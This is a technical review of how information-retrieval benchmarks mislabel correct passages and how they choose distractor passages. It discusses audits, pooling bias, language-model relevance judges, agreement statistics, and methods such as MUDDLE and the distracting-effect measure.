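Several teams have re-examined passages that a benchmark counts as wrong. Their figures are not directly comparable because some are shares of queries and others are shares of a system's errors.

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022) did an early audit for *DuReader_retrieval*, a Chinese web search benchmark with over 90,000 queries and 8 million passages. They first labelled passages automatically, by looking for text that closely matched a human-written answer. For the development and test queries, they then combined the top 50 results of BM25 and four neural systems, used a reranker to choose five passages per query, and asked annotators to judge those. The average number of correct passages per query rose from 2.43 to 4.91, and 71.5% of queries had at least one that the automatic labels had missed. Some correct passages were still unlabelled. Qiu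 and colleagues looked at 100 queries for which their best system had no labelled passage in its top five, and found that about 14.8% of those 500 passages, or 74, were correct. With five passages per query, those 74 must cover at least 15 queries, so the system had found a correct passage for at least 15 of the 100 queries it seemed to have failed.

Two older Chinese medical benchmarks have far larger gaps. Both pair patients' questions from online forums with the replies they received, so a good reply to another patient's nearly identical question counts as wrong. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Enabling Efficient Chinese Medical Retrieval via Asymmetric Encoders*, retrieved 50 passages per query with one embedding model and had GPT-4o grade them.

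| Average per query | MedicalRetrieval | CmedqaRetrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Passages with an original "correct" label | 0.81 | 1.42 |
| Of these, passages that GPT-4o rejected | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Further passages that GPT-4o accepted | 8.56 | 18.98 |

On these figures, about a third of the original gold passages don't answer their query either. One query concerns a child with anaemia, a fever and a cough. The gold reply discusses only the anaemia, while a reply that covers all three counts as wrong. If a query has ten correct passages and only one is labelled, a perfect system that orders the ten at random ranks the labelled one first only one time in ten.

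Human assessors re-judged 500 of the passages that GPT-4o had added and agreed with it on 92%, so most of the gap is probably real. The sample contained no passages that GPT-4o had rejected, so it can't be used to estimate how many correct passages GPT-4o overlooked. The audit also excluded any passage that the one embedding model ranked below 50.

The best evidence for business documents comes from *REAL-MM-RAG* (Wasserman, Pony and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of page images from IBM's financial and technical documents. A model that reads both images and text compared each query with every page, and the team kept only queries that a single page answered. They then sampled cases from this benchmark and two earlier ones, ViDoRe and MMLongBench, in which the retrieval model ColQwen had ranked a supposedly wrong page first. Five annotators judged whether that page answered the query. They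 said it did in 86.9% of responses for ViDoRe, 77.8% for MMLongBench and 31.9% for REAL-MM-RAG.

These are shares of one system's errors, not of all items. If a system scores 90% and four-fifths of its errors are really correct answers, its true accuracy is 98%, and the fault affects 8% of items. The sample was also small, with 234 responses across the three benchmarks. Still, it shows that nearly a third of apparent errors can be correct answers even after a model has checked every page.

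*MRMR*, by Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), is a benchmark of expert questions with images, in fields such as medicine and engineering. For its knowledge questions, GPT-5 screened passages from web pages and human experts validated them. Passages that both labelled relevant became gold, and those that both labelled irrelevant became hard negatives. The team discarded the ambiguous passages, which made up 30% to 60% of the total depending on the field. The remaining labels should be clean, but the benchmark excludes many of the borderline passages that make professional searches difficult.

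Zhang and colleagues then added about 25,000 documents from a general collection to the corpus. They did not judge these documents because they assumed that very few would answer such specialised questions. The assumption is plausible, but the error analysis they cite for it covers 30 cases and describes the model's errors without giving a rate of missed passages.

### When missing labels change the ranking of systems

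Most users of a benchmark want to know which system is better, and incomplete labels might be good enough for that. *Evaluating D-MERIT of Partial-annotation on Information Retrieval* (Rassin, Fairstein and colleagues, 2024) tests this with a collection in which nearly every correct passage has a label. Each query names a group, such as the camouflage artists of the First World War, and a passage is correct if it shows that someone or something belongs to that group. The team took each group's members from Wikipedia's lists, gathered the introductions of articles that link to those members, and had GPT-4 judge about 250,000 candidate passages. The collection has 1,196 queries, with a mean of 50 correct passages per query and a median of 22.

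They then deleted all but one label per query, ranked 12 search systems by recall@20, and compared this ranking with the one from the full labels. The error rate is the share of system pairs that the two rankings order differently.

| Rule for keeping one label | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.2% |
| Shortest passage | 15.1% |
| Passage from the most-linked article | 15.1% |
| First correct passage that a given system retrieves (average over 12 systems) | 19.2% |
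| Longest passage | 22.8% |

Randomly deleting 98% of the labels hardly changed the ranking. A selection rule that favors some systems over others does distort it. QLD, a keyword-based system, ranked first (excluding BM25 itself) when BM25 picked the labels, and last when any of several embedding models picked them. Real benchmarks resemble these biased cases because an examiner or annotator can label only what some search tool has shown them.

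The error rate also depends on how far apart the systems are. The order was wrong for 17.1% of pairs with a very clear difference on the full labels (p below 0.01), a third of pairs with p between 0.01 and 0.05, and half of the rest, which is no better than chance. Rassin and colleagues conclude that a single label per query is probably adequate when one system is far ahead, but that seems generous given the 17.1% error rate. To reduce the error rate to about 10%, they needed labels for roughly 20% of the correct passages when the systems were clearly separated, and for almost all of them when the systems were close.

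Legal and patent queries usually have fewer correct passages than these Wikipedia groups, which leaves less room for biased selection. The same bias should still occur, though its rates may differ.

### Pooling and its blind spot

Pooling, which the TREC search evaluations made common, is the standard compromise between labelling one passage per query and labelling every passage. Several systems search the corpus for the same query, and the organisers merge their top results and remove duplicates. People then judge the merged set, and everything outside it counts as wrong.

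Rassin and colleagues measured what share of the correct passages pooling finds. For 23 queries, they merged the top 20 results from each of their 12 systems into a pool of 2,329 different passages. The pool contained 346 correct passages, including 35 that their own method had missed. That method had found 990, so the pool held only about a third of the 1,025 known correct passages. They estimate that pooling the top 100 results would raise the count to 638, or about 61% of the correct passages that would then be known. These queries are a severe test because they have more than 40 correct passages each, and a pool should do better where only two or three passages are correct.

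Pooling is biased against systems outside the pool. If BM25 contributed its top 20 passages, people have judged all of them. But if a new embedding model finds a correct passage that none of the pooled systems ranked highly, nobody has judged it and the model gets no credit. This penalty tends to grow as systems improve. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) cites measurements on a TREC test set from 2019. Of the unjudged passages in an older reranker's top ten, 50% were relevant, compared with 86% to 88% for newer rerankers that reason before scoring.

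Using a single system to build the pool is even riskier. For MRMR's theorem questions, Zhang and colleagues used the Qwen3 embedding model to find ten candidate passages per question, and GPT-5 chose the gold ones from these. When they later compared 14 models, the Qwen3 embedding model scored best in all four theorem subjects. It may simply be the best model, since it also did well on tasks with other label sources, and 63.6% of the gold theorem passages came from web pages rather than this pool. But this design cannot rule out that the labels favour it.

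### Refusals that only look correct

Missing labels also distort tests of abstention, which measure whether a model declines to answer when the retrieved passages don't contain the answer. To score a refusal, testers must know whether the answer was there, and a common shortcut is to treat the passages as insufficient whenever none is labeled gold.

Kochergin and Konovalov tested this shortcut on RECOR, a benchmark of conversations in 11 fields, including law, medicine and economics. In one item, the user asks why glucose meters don't detect other sugars. One retrieved passage explains that the meter's enzyme reacts only with D-glucose. This passage counts as wrong, although the gold passage contains the same text word for word. The shortcut therefore scores an answer based on this passage as a mistake and a refusal as correct.

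They ran four retrieval systems on 858 questions and took the top five passages from each. They then used phi-4, an open language model, to judge whether each set of passages supported the reference answer. The last two columns show how often the shortcut is right when it labels a set insufficient, excluding sets with a partial answer. The final column comes from a smaller check with Claude Opus 5.5, which was not shown the source or official label of each set.

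| Retrieval system | nDCG@10 | Sets without a gold passage | Of these, sets with the answer | Shortcut right (phi-4) | Shortcut right (Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, latest question only | 0.18 | 72% | 28% | 68% | 70% |
| BM25 with conversation history | 0.44 | 35% | 45% | 44% | 62% |
| BM25 with model-written queries | 0.55 | 23% | 68% | 18% | 23% |
| The same plus an embedding model | 0.59 | 18% | 72% | 10% | 21% |

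With the best retrieval system, 158 sets lacked a gold passage, but about 114 of them contained the answer. Part of the decline occurs because a good system rarely returns a set that truly lacks the answer, so most of the sets without a gold passage are mislabelled.

All of these labels come from language models, but other evidence supports them. With the third system, 16% of the sets without a gold passage contained a near-verbatim copy of one, which a program can detect without judging relevance. Qwen3-4B, a small model, answered 62% to 67% of the questions correctly when phi-4 had found the answer in a set without gold, compared with 23% to 30% when phi-4 had not. Without any passages, Qwen3-4B correctly answered 1% of the questions for which phi-4 had found the answer.

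The shortcut changes conclusions about models. With the best retrieval system, Qwen3-4B scored close to chance under the shortcut at distinguishing sets with the answer from sets without it, but 0.72 under phi-4's labels, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Kochergin and Konovalov replaced the shortcut with phi-4's labels, 75 of 258 comparisons that a study of abstention might report changed direction or statistical significance. Replacing phi-4 with another judge changed the significance of only 25 comparisons and the direction of none.

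The same problem appeared in MTRAG, whose labels come from human annotators. Of the stronger systems' sets without a gold passage, 38% to 40% contained the answer. The annotators' judgments were sound but covered too few passages. Kochergin and Konovalov traced 109 sets from one system that contained the answer without a gold passage. In 56 of them, the answer came only from passages that the annotators had never seen for that question, and in one it came only from passages that they had seen and rejected.

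### Finding and repairing the faulty items

A builder can repair a benchmark by pooling, but the pool needs systems that fail in different ways. BM25, embedding models from two or three developers and a reranker are a reasonable minimum. Adding the passages most likely to be correct to the pool also makes sense. In RECOR, 41% of the third system's answers in sets without the gold passage came from hard negatives collected for the same question. Another 19% came from the gold passage of a different question in the conversation, 14% from near copies of the gold passage, and 13% from another part of the same page.

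Experts should then judge the passages in random order, without knowing which one is gold, which system found each one or how highly each ranked. Mixing in some passages known to be irrelevant shows whether an expert is too lenient. Including the gold passage tests whether it answers the query. Two experts should judge each passage, with a third to settle disagreements. How often the first two agree indicates how clear the relevance rule is.

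The cost of checking depends on the format. A test of 500 items with five candidates each has 2,000 distractors. One expert who spent two minutes on each and charged $500 an hour, the rate for lawyers in the contract estimate mentioned earlier, could check them all for about $33,000. If the test instead has 500 queries over a whole corpus, judging a pool of 30 passages for each query takes 15,000 judgments and costs $250,000 at the same speed and rate, and most of the corpus is still unread.

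When the experts find another correct passage, the builder can add it to the gold passages, remove it or drop the whole item. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, compared these options on training data. GPT-4o-mini looked for correct passages among the hard negatives of seven datasets, and GPT-4o re-checked the ones it found. The team then trained the same embedding model on each version of the data:

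| Treatment of missed passages | nDCG@10 on 16 test sets | On the 7 test sets unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.508 | 0.425 |
| Drop the whole item | 0.506 | 0.423 |
| Remove the passage | 0.511 | 0.431 |
| Relabel it as correct | 0.515 | 0.445 |

Relabelling worked best, probably because it adds information while the other treatments only remove errors. The gains are small, and the experiment does not show which treatment makes a test set more valid. Dropping items can also remove much of the data. In MS MARCO, a large web search dataset, 326,301 of 485,823 training items had at least one missed passage (67%, although the paper's text gives 56%). Dropping items also changes what a test covers, since questions on common topics are the most likely to have several answers.

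If a distractor in a candidate list also answers the query, the simplest repair is to replace it and check the replacement. In a corpus, the passage may be gold for another query, and deleting it would make that item invalid. It is safer to label the passage as correct for the affected query, or to ignore it when scoring that query. A query with many correct passages is often too vague. Thakur and colleagues dropped items with more than seven missed passages for this reason, and Wasserman and colleagues filtered out questions such as one that asked about net revenue in 2020 without naming the company.

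After the repair, the builder can estimate how often correct passages are still marked wrong by running a system that did not contribute to the pool and having experts judge a sample of its apparent errors. If the system is marked wrong on 30% of items and experts find that 10% of the sampled errors are correct, about 3% of all items are still scored incorrectly for that system.

### Language models as relevance judges

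The main argument for using language models as judges is scale. Wasserman and colleagues had about 5,000 queries across four collections of roughly 2,000 pages each. Checking every query against every page in its collection takes around ten million comparisons, more than any team of experts could do. The gains from relabelled training data also suggest that the models' labels are informative.

Some studies report high agreement between language models and people. Jiang and colleagues built a new medical benchmark by having three language models grade each passage and keeping it as gold only if all three accepted it. A clinical expert then re-labelled 5,000 pairs of queries and passages and agreed with the final labels on 93.3% of them. But this figure leaves out the hard pairs, because the team had already discarded those on which the models disagreed. In a sample of 100 disagreements, half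 were borderline cases, and 38 arose because a model lacked medical knowledge.

Rassin and colleagues found that human raters agreed with 84.7% of GPT-4's labels on 1,300 passages. The raters could see GPT-4's verdict, which may have swayed them. Even so, they rejected 141 of the 650 passages that GPT-4 had called relevant, or 22%, and overturned only 57 of its 650 negative verdicts. When Thakur and colleagues hid the model's verdict from three assessors, agreement on 670 passages was much weaker, with a kappa of 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for GPT-4o-mini. (Kappa, explained below, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.)

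Leniency varies widely between judge models. Kochergin and Konovalov gave their judges sets of passages retrieved for a different conversation, which should almost never contain the answer. Qwen3-14B accepted none of the 858 sets and phi-4 accepted 4%, but four smaller models accepted between 7% and 31%. A test like this takes little work and would catch a judge that accepts anything on roughly the right subject.

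A more serious objection is circularity. If the judge and the system under test are built on the same or related models, they may misread a passage in the same way, and the system will get credit for the shared mistake. A system that is better than the judge loses points wherever it is right and the judge is wrong. The choice of items can also introduce circularity. For MRMR's theorem tasks, Zhang and colleagues excluded every question that GPT-5 answered incorrectly, so those tasks contain no problem that was too hard for GPT-5. Kochergin and Konovalov acknowledge as a limitation that one Claude model wrote some of their search queries and another audited the results.

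GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are probably better judges, but the circularity remains. None of these studies compares a model with patent examiners or practising lawyers. The most defensible use of models is to have them read far more of the corpus than people can and flag passages for experts, who then decide the test set's labels. The experts should also see a sample of the passages the model rejected. If a model has to make the final decision, it should come from a different family than the systems being tested.

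### Why agreement statistics diverge

Raw agreement is the share of passages on which two judges give the same verdict. It can be high by chance when almost every passage is wrong, because two judges who nearly always say "wrong" will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both correct for this with the formula (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement), but they estimate chance agreement differently.

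For kappa, chance agreement is what the judges would reach if each gave out verdicts at random in their usual proportions. For AC1 with two possible verdicts, it is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of passages that the judges call correct. Here are two invented samples of 100 passages, with the disagreements split evenly between the judges:

| | Half the passages correct | Few passages correct |
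|---|---|---|
| Both judges say "correct" | 46 | 2 |
| Both judges say "wrong" | 46 | 90 |
| They disagree | 8 | 8 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement for kappa | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Chance agreement for AC1 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

In the second sample, each judge marks 94% of the passages "wrong", so most of their agreement counts as chance under kappa. AC1 is based on the assumption that lopsided verdicts mean most passages were easy to judge, so very little of the agreement counts as chance.

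Kappa is a more useful warning than AC1 in a search for unlabelled correct passages, because the rare verdict, "correct", is the one that matters. Of the ten passages in the second sample that at least one judge called correct, the judges agreed on only two, a disagreement that isn't apparent from the AC1 of 0.91. But a low kappa doesn't always mean the judges are poor. Kochergin and Konovalov found that kappa between their judges fell for stronger retrieval systems while raw agreement and AC1 did not, which fits the growing share of sets that contained the answer.

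The way passages are sampled can make kappa meaningless. In the audit of the older medical benchmarks, GPT-4o had called all 500 sampled passages correct, and the assessors accepted 92% of them. The agreement expected by chance is also 92%, so kappa is zero however good the labels are. Publishing the full table of verdicts avoids most of these problems. But no agreement statistic shows that the judges are right. In the abstention audit, two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 agreed on 97% of the sets, which Kochergin and Konovalov rightly describe as one model's consistency with itself.

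### One label, several labels or grades

Suppose that a repair has turned up a second fully correct passage for a query that also has a silver passage. A system ranks the new passage first, the silver one second and the original gold one third. Its score depends on which labels the benchmark uses:

| Labels | Accuracy | Reciprocal rank | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gold passage only | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
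| Both correct passages | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Both correct passages at grade 2, silver at grade 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

A single gold label suits candidate lists, where the builder can check every distractor and replace any that turns out to be correct. In a large corpus, a single label is hard to justify, and accepting several passages is usually better. The builder then has to record whether the gold passages are alternatives or parts of one answer. A lawyer who needs an authority for a rule may be satisfied with any one of three judgments, so the system only has to find one. A patent examiner needs evidence for each feature of a claim, so the system has to find a passage for every feature.

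Grades can mark a passage as useful but not a full answer, as FormBench does for chemically similar passages. They need written rules that experts can apply consistently. The scale that Jiang and colleagues gave their models separates passages that answer the question from passages on the same disease or drug that serve a different purpose. For patents, the number of disclosed features would be a natural grade, but it requires judging every feature. Grades are probably worth the effort only where professionals already record such distinctions, or where a trial shows that two experts usually choose the same grade.

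## Choosing the distractors

Once experts have checked the gold passages, an item's difficulty depends largely on the wrong passages listed with them. If only one passage in a candidate list is about drinking vessels, a system can choose it without comparing any feature of the bottle claim with the passage.

HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions from 2018, is an early case of this fault. Most of its questions were meant to require two Wikipedia paragraphs, and each comes with eight distractors that a keyword search found similar to the question. One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a certain reserve protects. The reader is meant to learn from one paragraph that the animal is the bonobo, and from another that it was once called the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so the reader can find the answer there without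 first identifying the animal. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, checked 100 questions that link two paragraphs in this way. Weak distractors made 35 of them answerable from a single paragraph. A model that read each paragraph on its own scored 67 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers, while the best systems at the time scored about 70.

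The team then used this model to choose new distractors. From 50 keyword-search results for each question, they kept the eight paragraphs that the model rated most likely to contain an answer. Its score fell to 47, but rose to 60 after they retrained it on questions with distractors of the same kind. The model still couldn't combine paragraphs, so about two-thirds of the fall had come from unfamiliar distractors. *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (2019) took the more direct approach of generating documents designed to block the shortcut. Similarly, if a question about professional documents asks for a notice period, some distractors should contain other notice periods.

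### Random passages and passages from the same file

A random distractor tests only whether a system recognises the subject of the query, so four random patents in a list of five would make the task trivial. Random distractors are more useful in a large corpus, where a system has to pick out one subject among thousands, and as a control for measuring how much harder the chosen distractors are. They can also be correct by accident, especially in a narrow collection. If a thousand contracts are based on one template, a random clause may match the gold passage word for word.

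Premasiri and Ranasinghe used other passages from the same document as distractors. These test whether a system can find the right paragraph when the subject, author and vocabulary stay the same, and the system can't rule them out by their writing style. However, documents repeat information, so some of these passages may also be correct. The test also doesn't measure whether a system would have found the right document.

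Silver passages, like those in PI4PC, test whether a system can tell which claim a passage matches. They are all relevant to the case, so recognising the subject doesn't help. The labels are less certain, though, because claims in one application share features. A paragraph that the examiner cited against claim 2 may also disclose everything in claim 1. A file may contain few silver passages, so the builder usually needs other distractors.

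### Search results and shared technical terms

Most hard negatives come from the top of a search ranking. BM25 results test whether a system can reject passages that only share wording with the query, and embedding results test whether it can detect the detail that makes a similar passage wrong. Both methods work in any field and require few resources.

The drawback of using high-ranking passages as distractors is that they may well be correct. *ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for this in training data. A language model reads each candidate and copies out a short extract that answers the query, or reports that there is none. It then ranks the extracts by how directly they answer the query. A candidate that ranks above the gold passage becomes another gold passage. The method drops any candidate that ranks below the gold passage but still contains part of an answer,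 and keeps the rest as distractors.

This rule would remove some of the best distractors from a patent benchmark. The sports-bottle passage discloses the sensor in the claim, so the language model would probably copy out that part, and the method would drop the passage. Choi and colleagues also describe filters that discard negatives too similar to the gold passage, which could have the same effect. In a test set, sending such borderline passages to an expert seems better than deleting them.

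A search can only return what the collection contains, so a benchmark builder who wants to test whether systems notice when a clause has thirty days instead of sixty may find no such clause. A high search score also doesn't show which requirement of the query a passage fails to meet, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Hard Negatives Hurt*.

Another option is to choose passages that share technical terms with the gold passage. For FormBench, Venugopal and colleagues extracted terms such as ingredients and process conditions from each passage. They calculated the overlap between two passages by dividing the number of terms they share by the number of distinct terms across both. If each passage has ten terms and they share six, the overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. The team chose hard negatives with an overlap between 0.30 and 0.50, and easier "soft negatives" with an overlap between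 0.05 and 0.15.

This tests whether a system knows what an ingredient does, because the same surfactant can be an emulsifier in one product and a wetting agent in another. The overlap is only a rough guide to relevance, however. Four formulation scientists ranked the hard negative above the soft one in 59.7% of 72 judgements. The 95% interval, 48% to 70%, includes the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o ranked the hard negative higher in 64.7% of 1,000 cases, so the bands probably carry some information.

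### Passages written by a language model

If the collection lacks a suitable distractor, a language model can write one. For example, it can copy the gold passage and change one fact, to test whether a system notices the change. *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (2026), a paper on testing search agents, requires each distractor to keep the topic and names of the gold document but alter at least one key fact or sign of reliability, such as a date, a version or a number. The query must specify the altered detail, so that a reader can reject the passage without knowing how the annotators labelled it. The paper also bans phrases such as "test sample" that would reveal the passage as a distractor.

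Language models write many poor distractors when they aren't given detailed instructions. Zhang, Li and colleagues had a language model write three hard negatives for each of 2,000 queries from a Chinese web search dataset. They used an embedding model to map these passages together with the queries, the correct passages and hard negatives from BM25. About 24% of the generated passages fell into clusters that contained only generated passages. In a closer look at 600 samples, passages in these clusters were more often generic or off the subject. The better distractors changed a specific detail, such as a name or a date.

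Even good generated passages had a recognisable style. When the team trained an embedding model on a mixture of BM25 and generated negatives, it soon learned to reject the generated ones. The weight of each generated passage in training fell by a factor of more than a thousand, while the BM25 passages stayed hard. The team concludes that the model was judging passages by their source instead of by whether they answered the query. A model trained only on generated negatives scored almost zero on three of four search benchmarks.

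A test set can have the same weakness. If the gold passage is the only one that a person wrote, a system may find it by its style. Zhang, Li and colleagues improve the distractors' content by having the language model list the requirements that the correct passage meets and then break one of them. For the bottle claim, the model could keep the sensor and the light but make the light respond to an empty bottle. The distractors still have the model's style, which the team counters separately during training. A benchmark builder could have the same model lightly rewrite the gold passage, but then no passage in the test would be a real document. Making a distractor by changing one number in a real passage leaves fewer traces of style.

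### Measuring how distracting a passage is

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure how strongly a single wrong passage misleads a language model. They give the model a question and the passage, and tell it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers instead of abstaining:

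DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

Here q is the question and p is the passage. If the model abstains with a probability of 0.15, the distracting effect is 0.85. The measure takes little compute because the model only processes the prompt, without writing an answer.

A distractor must not support the correct answer, so the team excluded any passage that contained the answer or from which a separate model could infer it. A high value can also have causes other than the passage, since a model may answer from memory or ignore the instruction to abstain, as Falcon-3-3B often did. These habits should affect all passages for the same question about equally, so Amiraz and colleagues use the measure to rank those passages against each other.

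They found candidates with an ordinary embedding search and with a variant they call answer-skewed search, which looks for passages close to the question but far from its answer. The simpler version searches with this vector:

E(q) − λE(a)

E(q) is the vector of the question, E(a) is the vector of the correct answer, and λ sets how strongly the search avoids the answer. The score of a passage is then its similarity to the question minus λ times its similarity to the answer. Here are invented values for a question about a supplier's notice period:

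| Passage | Similarity to question | Similarity to answer | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold clause | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Clause on the customer's notice period | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Clause on parking | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Ordinary search (λ = 0) ranks the gold clause first. With λ at 1, the related clause comes first, which is the aim. With λ at 2, the parking clause comes first because the search has moved too far from the subject. The team saw the same pattern in tests on 700 questions, where 1 worked best. At 0.5 the search returned almost the same passages as ordinary search, and at 2 the average distracting effect was only 0.08.

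A second version subtracts only the part of the question's vector that points in the direction of the answer:

E(q) − λ × [E(q)·E(a) / ‖E(a)‖²] × E(a)

The two versions gave similar results, and the team used the first. A patent claim has no short answer to subtract. A benchmark builder could try subtracting the text of the decisive feature instead, such as the timed light, but the experiments did not test this.

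The team also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four types of distractor. The examples below are invented, for a contract in which the supplier must give sixty days' notice:

| Type | What the passage does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related topic | Discusses something close to the question without answering it | "The Customer may terminate this agreement on ninety days' notice." |
| Hypothetical | Gives a different answer for an imagined or past situation | "Under the 2019 agreement, the Supplier could terminate on thirty days' notice." |
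| Negation | Gives a wrong answer and says that it is wrong | "It is a mistake to think that the Supplier can terminate on thirty days' notice." |
| Modal statement | Gives a wrong answer as a possibility | "The Supplier may be able to terminate on thirty days' notice, but this is unconfirmed." |

Amiraz and colleagues compared the methods on 4,700 general-knowledge questions. Ordinary embedding search followed by a reranker most often gave the most distracting passage. Modal statements were, on average, the most distracting type of generated passage. Related-topic passages and answer-skewed search without a reranker were among the weakest. But for about 48% of questions, some other method beat ordinary search with a reranker, so a mixture gave harder distractors than any single method. These figures are for Llama-3.1-8B, and the other six models showed similar trends.

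The measure also predicted how much a passage harms accuracy when the gold passage is in the prompt too. With the gold passage alone, the seven models answered between 78.5% and 84.1% of questions correctly. Adding a passage with a distracting effect below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points, and adding one above 0.8 lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5.

These were open models from 2024, and the passages came from Wikipedia, so the methods could rank differently on professional documents. Contracts rarely include a wrong term in order to deny it, although a lawyer's letter might. Patents routinely use "may" to describe optional features, and an examiner can still cite those features as disclosed, so uncertain wording doesn't make a patent passage wrong.

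### MUDDLE, a full procedure

When a model fails on a prompt with several documents, the cause may be the length of the prompt or the resemblance between the documents. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, built a test to separate the two. They took 270 questions that people had written about 85 long PDFs, including academic papers, product manuals, financial reports and court filings. The model reads the source document alone or with two or four other documents. The team selected these documents as follows:

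1. **Search.** For academic papers, they took the top eight results from Semantic Scholar, a search service for research papers. For other documents, they extracted keywords from the source and its questions and searched the web for PDFs.
2. **Similarity bands.** They kept web results whose TF-IDF similarity to the source was between about 0.30 and 0.85, which removed unrelated documents and near copies. In addition, the word overlap between any final hard negative and the source had to be below 0.45, on the same kind of ratio as the FormBench term overlap.
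3. **Leak check.** Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to answer the question from the candidate's title and abstract. If it gave an answer, a second call compared this with the correct one, and a match ruled the candidate out. Another Claude reviewer rated the remaining candidates on subject, leakage and document type, and the team replaced the weak ones.
4. **Human review.** People checked whether the source contained the answer, whether any distractor leaked it and whether the distractors were on the subject. Of 274 items, 232 passed and 42 needed repair.
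5. **Matched random distractors.** Every distractor had to be 10 to 40 pages long. The random distractors for a question are hard negatives that the team had collected for other questions, so both groups contain the same kinds of document.

The leak check is the weakest step. The model read only titles and abstracts, but the answer to a detailed question is more likely to be in the body of the document, such as in a table. A separate word-matching check skipped short words and small numbers, which are the answers to many questions about reports. The human reviewers may have caught some of the leaks. Any that remain would make hard negatives look less harmful than they are, because a model could find the correct answer in them.

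The random control is the best part of MUDDLE's design, and it would also work for patent paragraphs or contract clauses. A builder who compares hard negatives with random documents of another kind or length can't tell which difference affected the results. MUDDLE's match in length is close but imperfect. With two distractors, the median prompt with hard negatives had 11% more characters than the median prompt with random distractors, and with four it had 6% more.

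Here is the share of questions that each model answered correctly:

| Condition | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3.5-flash | grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source alone | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Two hard negatives | 73.7% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| Two random distractors | 76.7% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Four hard negatives | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |
| Four random distractors | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |

Hard negatives hurt gpt-5-mini more than random distractors did at both sizes, by 3.0 and 4.1 points, and the difference is statistically significant when the two sizes are pooled (p = 0.016). But Gemini scored 1.5 points higher with four hard negatives than with four random distractors, and Grok scored slightly higher with hard negatives when there were two. These reversals amount to four and two questions out of 270, and each model ran only once, so they could easily be chance. Still, Luo and colleagues call the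 effect "directionally consistent", which is too strong when two of six comparisons point the other way. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that similar documents mislead gpt-5-mini, but little evidence about the other two models.

Much longer lists of distractors can have a larger effect. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with one gold passage and many distractors of 100 to 150 tokens each. They mixed hard negatives from BM25 with either random Wikipedia passages or a repeated filler sentence, and shuffled the order. They used GPT-4o-mini to remove hard negatives that contained the answer. In one setting with filler, the first 10% of hard negatives accounted for 58% of the total loss in accuracy.

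Gao and colleagues explain this by how a language model divides its attention among passages. Each passage receives a share proportional to e raised to its score. In their example, the gold passage scores 9, a hard negative 8 and a filler passage 1. With 100 filler passages, the gold passage gets 97% of the attention. Its share falls to 21% if ten of them are replaced with hard negatives, and to 3% if all 100 are. Making every distractor in a long prompt hard therefore adds little difficulty beyond making a tenth of them hard. But 10% of a 128,000-token prompt is still about 100 passages, so the result is weak evidence about lists of five.

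### Length, format and position

A system can sometimes pick the gold passage by features unrelated to the query. Ermilov (2026), in *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience*, looked for such clues in 505 four-option questions written by GPT-5.2. The correct option was the longest in over 55% of questions, compared with 25% expected by chance. The word "always" occurred 49 times, only in wrong options, and "may" 13 times, only in correct ones. The prompt may have contributed to the length difference, because the correct option was the longest in two of its three examples.

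Ermilov lengthened 136 wrong options, replaced "always" with words such as "invariably", and added "may" to 13 wrong options. The correct option was still the longest in 43.2% of questions, and the replacements for "always" still occurred only in wrong options. Ermilov argues that the remaining clues help all models equally and so don't affect comparisons between them.

Long distractors could make a test easier for an embedding model and harder for a language model that reads a candidate list, because systems react to length in different ways. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports that models which read images and text favour longer options when the visual difference is subtle. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested embedding models on pairs of documents that differed in one property,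 using 250 questions for each property. The models preferred shorter documents, documents with the answer near the start, and documents that repeated the name in the question or spelled it in exactly the same way. In a test that combined these preferences, one document repeated the name but lacked the answer, and the other had the answer in the middle of unrelated text. Even the best models chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time.

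The safest way to balance length is to choose different passages, because editing them can introduce new clues, as the substitutes for "always" did. For a 150-word gold passage, a builder might accept distractors of 120 to 180 words, some longer and some shorter. The builder should extract text from all passages the same way, either keeping or removing paragraph numbers and headings throughout, and shuffle the order of the candidates. A passage's position within the document can also be a clue. If examiners mostly cite the detailed description of a patent, distractors from the background section would be easy to rule out.

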